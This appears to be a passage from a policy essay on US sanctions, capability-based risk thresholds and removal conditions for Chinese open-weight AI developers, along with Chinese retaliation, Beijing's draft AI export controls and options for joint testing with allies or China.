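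A risk threshold that applies to all models treats Chinese and American developers alike, but the cost of testing can still favour large companies. If compliance cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 0.02% of revenue at a lab with $10 billion in revenue and 20% at a start-up with $10 million. The government could remove most of this disadvantage by paying for the tests itself.

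Closed labs might also gain from a fair test. If the test accounts for how easily people can remove an open model's refusals, the open model may fail where an equally capable closed one passes. The difference in treatment would reflect a real difference in risk, but customers would still move to the closed lab.

The exemption's effect depends on how it defines "small". An exemption for every company with revenue below $500 million a year would have covered Z.ai at its first-half revenue pace, although Z.ai's September model could build complete exploits on its own. An exemption based on the model's capability would avoid this problem, because it would cover a university's weak model but not a dangerous one from a company with little revenue.

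### Would sanctions protect the closed labs?

Some critics think the closed labs want restrictions to remove cheaper competitors. A broad ban on Chinese models would help those labs, whatever their reasons for supporting it. Z.ai's share price jumped after the limits on Anthropic, which suggests that investors expect a developer to gain when the government restricts a competitor, although this was only one jump and may have had several causes.

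Closed labs would gain only a limited benefit from a ban because they also compete with one another. Anthropic could not simply double its prices while OpenAI sold GPT-6.1 Sol at half the price of Opus 5.5. Still, a ban would remove some of the pressure that Moonshot puts on both companies.

Exempting small firms from safety rules would protect American start-ups that train modest models, and it is a good answer to the worry that only Anthropic and OpenAI could afford to comply. But an exemption based on capability would not cover Moonshot, whose models are too capable. If the government excluded K3.1 Pro without testing it, the closed labs would lose a strong competitor even if every American start-up were exempt.

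Supporters of sanctions also argue that distillation is itself unfair competition. A developer that copies another lab's answers avoids part of the cost of producing them and can charge less. Penalising this would protect the labs' investment, much as patent law does, and could benefit users in the long run if it kept the labs willing to pay for research.

But this argument supports action only against developers that copied, and only in proportion to what they gained. If copying saved a developer a tenth of its costs, permanently excluding it from the American market would take away far more than it gained. Nobody has publicly established what copying contributed to Kimi K3. A Chinese developer that trained its models without distillation should be able to keep its customers.

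If a restricted developer can return to the market by passing a test or stopping the conduct that led to the measure, closed labs will face its competition again once the problem is fixed. A ban based only on nationality gives those labs lasting protection from every Chinese competitor, including those with safe models and honest training methods.

### Effects in other countries

Under a US ban, Moonshot could still sell in Brazil, Indonesia or Germany, so it could lose much less than its American users. Suppose, again with invented figures, that American companies spend $1 billion a year on K3.1 Pro through American hosts, and the hosts pass $100 million of this to Moonshot. If the next best models would cost these companies $1.4 billion, the ban costs them $400 million a year and Moonshot $100 million. Counting Americans who downloaded the weights for free would increase the users' loss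 but not Moonshot's.

Foreign rivals of those American companies would gain an advantage. A software firm in Singapore could keep paying $4,000 a month for K3.1 Pro while its American competitor paid $8,000 for Opus 5.5. Foreign hosts would also gain. If Microsoft had to drop Kimi models from its cloud, a Brazilian customer using one there might move to a host outside the United States, and might move its other business there too.

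Moonshot could make up part of its loss this way, though other governments might follow Washington. Malaysia's advice to data centres after the November listings, for example, went further than the Entity List required. Blocking would also affect more of a developer's foreign business than an ICTS order, because a German customer's bank may refuse to handle a payment to a company on a US sanctions list. If most of a developer's customers are outside the United States, a hosting ban could put 10% of its revenue at risk, and blocking could put several times that at risk.

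## Timing, retaliation and removal from a list

A threatened listing can stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model only if the developer believes that publishing will get it listed and that holding back will keep it off the list. The economist Thomas Schelling made the general point in *Arms and Influence* (1966). An armed guard who shouts "stop" has to convince an intruder that he will shoot if the intruder moves and that he won't if the intruder stands still, because an intruder who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

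The developer in the earlier example would lose $150 million a year if listed. Its chance of being listed is 40% if it publishes and 2% if it holds back, so compliance saves it an expected $57 million a year. If officials shelve half their listings for diplomatic reasons, the 40% falls to 20% and the expected saving falls to $27 million.

### Listings held back during trade talks

Diplomacy seems to have set the timing of the withheld DeepSeek listing. Collins notes that a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping was approaching. This account comes from anonymous sources, but DeepSeek's behaviour supports it. While the listing waited, DeepSeek released V4-Pro, a much more capable model than its 2025 ones, and the release does not seem to have sped up the listing. The reported case against the company concerned military and intelligence ties, so model risk probably never affected the timing.

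Beijing treated the delay as a matter between governments. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Professor Hu Qimu of Huaqiao University calling it "a positive signal to help further stabilize bilateral ties". A listing held back to stabilize relations is a threat against the Chinese government, which could prevent it with trade concessions. No change DeepSeek made to its models would have the same effect.

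Delaying a listing can still be the right choice. The United States and China set up an AI dialogue in September 2026, and listing more than 100 Chinese companies in June might have prevented it, though nobody can prove this. But other developers also learn from the delay that a listing depends on the trade talks. A government that wants a risk threshold to deter them should set a deadline after each test for deciding whether to list the developer, and publish its reasons if it decides not to. The President could keep the power to postpone the penalty, as long as each postponement was public and had an end date.

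### How China has responded

On 21 October 2026 China's commerce ministry objected to the order removing DeepSeek from US civilian agencies and to the trade-secret sanctions from two days earlier. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), the ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and told it to revoke the order and sanctions. The ministry promised "all necessary measures" without specifying any, and in the same statement asked the United States to make good use of the AI dialogue.

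Under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, China can refuse visas, freeze property in China and forbid people there to deal with a named party. The law covers those who help to make or carry out foreign measures against China, and it lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out such measures against them. An American cloud company with business in China could therefore be sued there for obeying US law if the Treasury blocked Moonshot.

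China's commerce ministry also keeps an unreliable entity list. It can bar a listed foreign company from trading with China or investing there, fine it and keep its staff out of the country. In October 2025 the ministry listed TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and had published findings on Huawei's. Earlier, in 2023, China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American chipmaker Micron.

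In 2026 much of the retaliation for American technology restrictions fell on other industries. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June. Two weeks later China banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies, including drone makers and rare-earth firms, according to CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that studies trade controls. China also barred its government from buying products made by 46 American companies, including defence firms.

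CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) describes a second round of Chinese countermeasures on 5 August, after the US restricted foreign communications equipment and imports from 43 Chinese companies. China put seven American firms on its retaliation list, tightened controls on drone exports to the United States and opened a security investigation into imported printers and copiers. Retaliation for an AI listing is likely to affect companies that have nothing to do with AI.

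Retaliation has also worked. Cui recounts in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* that China announced new controls on rare earths ten days after the Commerce Department issued its 50% rule on subsidiaries of listed companies in September 2025. According to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), a Chinese spokesperson presented the controls partly as a reply to the American rule, and some of them covered goods made outside China with Chinese materials or technology. Both governments suspended their measures that November. A Chinese developer could reasonably conclude that Beijing can sometimes get an American restriction lifted even if the developer changes nothing.

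### China's draft controls on AI exports

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. The draft would ban the export of large models trained on "core data", the category that Chinese law treats as most sensitive for national security. It would restrict the export of models of any size trained on "important data", the next category down.

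The draft also sets three thresholds for large models: training compute above 10^26 operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the world's top ten (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Meeting any one of them is enough (荣, 2026, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*). Kimi K3 probably falls below the compute threshold, but its 2.8 trillion parameters put it well above the parameter threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but it meets the capability threshold because it ranks in the top ten.

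Neither K3 nor V4-Pro would face much restriction in practice. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, which includes both models' published weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion parameters, but it is closed, so it gets no such exemption. Customers abroad could still use restricted models through an API, a website or an app, because the ministry does not count this as exporting the technology.

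A new model is not public before its developer uploads it, so the exemption cannot cover the upload. The ministry proposes automatic licences for open-source releases. In published answers to reporters, it says these would let companies report and export at almost the same moment.

The public comment period closed on 15 November. Until final rules take effect, companies must register before exporting a listed technology. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within about a week of the announcement, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. MiniMax's registration covers some unreleased models, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). The Chinese government can therefore learn of an open-weight release in advance, while Washington has no way to require such notice from a Chinese developer.

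### If Beijing limited releases itself

China could turn this registration into a real limit by making the licence discretionary for models above a threshold. Officials discussed a similar idea in July. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that the ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign downloads of their weights while still letting foreigners use their services. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China guessed that month that Beijing would let companies put a new model online at once but release its weights only after a security review.

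Schaefer describes Beijing as weighing competitiveness, security and control over its own technology. Officials fear that someone could use a Chinese model to attack Chinese infrastructure, or that the world would blame China for an attack elsewhere. But cheap models that customers can run themselves have given Chinese companies a rare chance to compete abroad, which a permanent ban on releasing weights would end. Xi also reaffirmed China's support for open source in a July speech. The October draft suggests that Beijing has mostly put competitiveness first so far, though officials could revise the thresholds or withdraw the automatic licence fairly easily.

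A Chinese review that blocked the release of dangerous model weights would remove most of the case for a US listing meant to deter their release. Beijing can refuse permission before publication, while Washington can only threaten a penalty. The review would also make sanctions on the developer harder to justify, because a developer that published with a licence would have its government's approval, and the US objection would be to the Chinese standard.

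The other purposes would remain. The review would not undo a company's theft of trade secrets, and American agencies would still have to worry about flaws in the models they run. Amodei's fear of a powerful model that only China's army can use might grow, since a model that fails the review would stay in China. Beijing also might not hold back the models that worry Washington most. A threshold set at the world's top ten covers the most valuable models, but a smaller model with unusual skill at attacking software could fall below all three thresholds.

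### Getting off a list

A credible threat of sanctions must also include a way off the list, and one US case is fairly encouraging. In February 2024 the Commerce Department put the Canadian company Sandvine on the Entity List because the Egyptian government had used its network equipment to censor the web and monitor people. The department removed Sandvine that October, after the company had left 32 countries, started leaving 24 more, added a human rights expert to its ethics committee and promised 1% of its profits to protecting internet freedom.

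Sandvine could not undo the surveillance that had already taken place, but the Commerce Department accepted changes in the company's customers and management as sufficient. This is a useful precedent for open-weight developers, who cannot undo a release either. However, Sandvine had to negotiate its terms after it was listed, and a developer needs to know the terms before deciding whether to publish. Such terms are hard to promise under the Entity List because any one department on the committee can block a removal.

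The removal procedure for financial sanctions is more flexible. A blocked company can ask OFAC to reconsider and can propose remedies, such as replacing its managers or reorganising its ownership. In the summer of 2026 OFAC opened a website for these petitions, with a guide to the documents it wants, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. The website makes applying easier, but it doesn't specify which change to a developer's models would be enough for removal.

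### A removal condition for a risk threshold

If the government lists a developer because a model crossed a risk threshold, testing the same model again is pointless. Its weights are fixed, so it will get about the same score, and the copies will stay in circulation. The cure has to lie in what the developer does next. A removal condition for cyber risk could read as follows:

1. The developer takes down its own copies of the listed model and stops licensing hosts to sell it.
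2. It gives the evaluators its next major model, in a version with the refusals removed, at least 14 days before publishing the weights.
3. The evaluators run the secret version of the attack exercise that led to the listing, with the same token limit. The model passes if its whole 95% range is below the threshold.
4. The developer promises to submit its major models in the same way for two years.
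5. The government removes the developer within 30 days of a pass. If the evaluators miss the 14-day deadline, the model counts as having passed.

CAISI and UK AISI could run the test together, as they did for Kimi K3. A Chinese developer may distrust both, so it should be able to ask for the test to be repeated by a laboratory from a list published in advance.

The third step is stricter than the rule for imposing a penalty, which should require the whole range to be above the threshold. It is fair for a developer that has already exceeded the threshold to bear more of the uncertainty, provided it can reduce that uncertainty by paying for more attempts. For example, if the threshold is a 40% success rate and the new model succeeds in 35 of 100 attempts, its range is about 26% to 45%, so it does not pass. If it keeps the same rate over 500 attempts, the range narrows to about 31% to 39%, and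 it passes. At Moonshot's prices for K3.1 Pro, 500 attempts of 100 million tokens each would cost at most $500,000.

A developer could also fail to produce another major model, or leave the field. The listing should therefore end once unlisted developers have published equally capable open-weight models, because the listed model then adds little risk. It should still last for a minimum term, and one year seems reasonable. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights 100 days after K3's, and a penalty that ended that quickly would be a weak deterrent. The developer's own later models should not count towards ending the listing.

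Some proposed remedies would achieve little. A new licence that forbids cyberattacks would not stop the people most likely to carry them out, and a patched version with better refusals would leave the original available. Telling software makers about the flaws the model can exploit would help more, because they could then fix those flaws. Such disclosure would be a good reason to shorten the minimum term, but not to skip the test of the next model.

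The notice of listing should also state that the threshold is the only ground. Otherwise Z.ai could complete every step toward removal and still stay on the Entity List for military ties, and other developers would conclude that they had nothing to gain by completing the steps. If the government has two grounds for listing a developer, it should make two listings, each with its own conditions for removal. A new executive order under IEEPA could contain the whole condition, which would avoid the need for a unanimous committee vote.

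### Acting alone, with allies or with China

A threat from Washington alone puts only part of a developer's business at risk. In the example above, a possible loss of $150 million a year made compliance worth $57 million. If publishing the weights is worth $80 million to the developer, it will publish them. If European, British and Japanese measures doubled the possible loss, compliance would be worth $114 million, and the developer would do better to withhold the weights.

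Allies would also face some of the retaliation. In July 2026 China put 14 EU entities on its export control list, according to a later issue of the Shenzhen bulletin, and it had recently listed 20 Japanese ones. Neither step is known to concern AI, but both show that China uses such measures against countries other than the United States. In August China's justice ministry, applying rules against improper foreign jurisdiction, found that the EU had overreached in investigating the Chinese retailer JD.com. Beijing could make the same objection if the European Commission demanded a Chinese developer's unpublished weights.

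| | United States alone | With allies | With China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on a release | Deters developers with many American customers | Deters more developers | Beijing can refuse a licence |
| Speed | Days to weeks | Probably months | Probably years |
| Main difficulty | Hosting moves abroad | Agreeing on a test and sharing the retaliation | Beijing would want limits on American releases too |

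Allied governments could use the joint British and American tests as the starting point for a shared threshold. Developers already notify the EU of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which would help the evaluators choose models to test. Each government could then attach its own consequence to the same result, with a market measure in the EU and a listing in the United States.

The US-China dialogue could lead to a wider agreement. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the two governments set it up in September, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. They have some common ground on substance, since China's draft would ban exports of AI technology that writes and alters malicious code on its own, and American evaluators test for closely related skills.

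Joint testing with China would be much harder than with Britain. A realistic attack exercise reveals what its designers know about breaking into networks, so neither country would want to hand over its secret version. The two countries could instead agree on a practice version and a threshold, each test their own developers' models before release, and exchange the scores. Open weights would make cheating risky, because the other country could download the published model and repeat the test. If the scores differed by more than chance could explain, the incident channel would be an obvious place to raise it.
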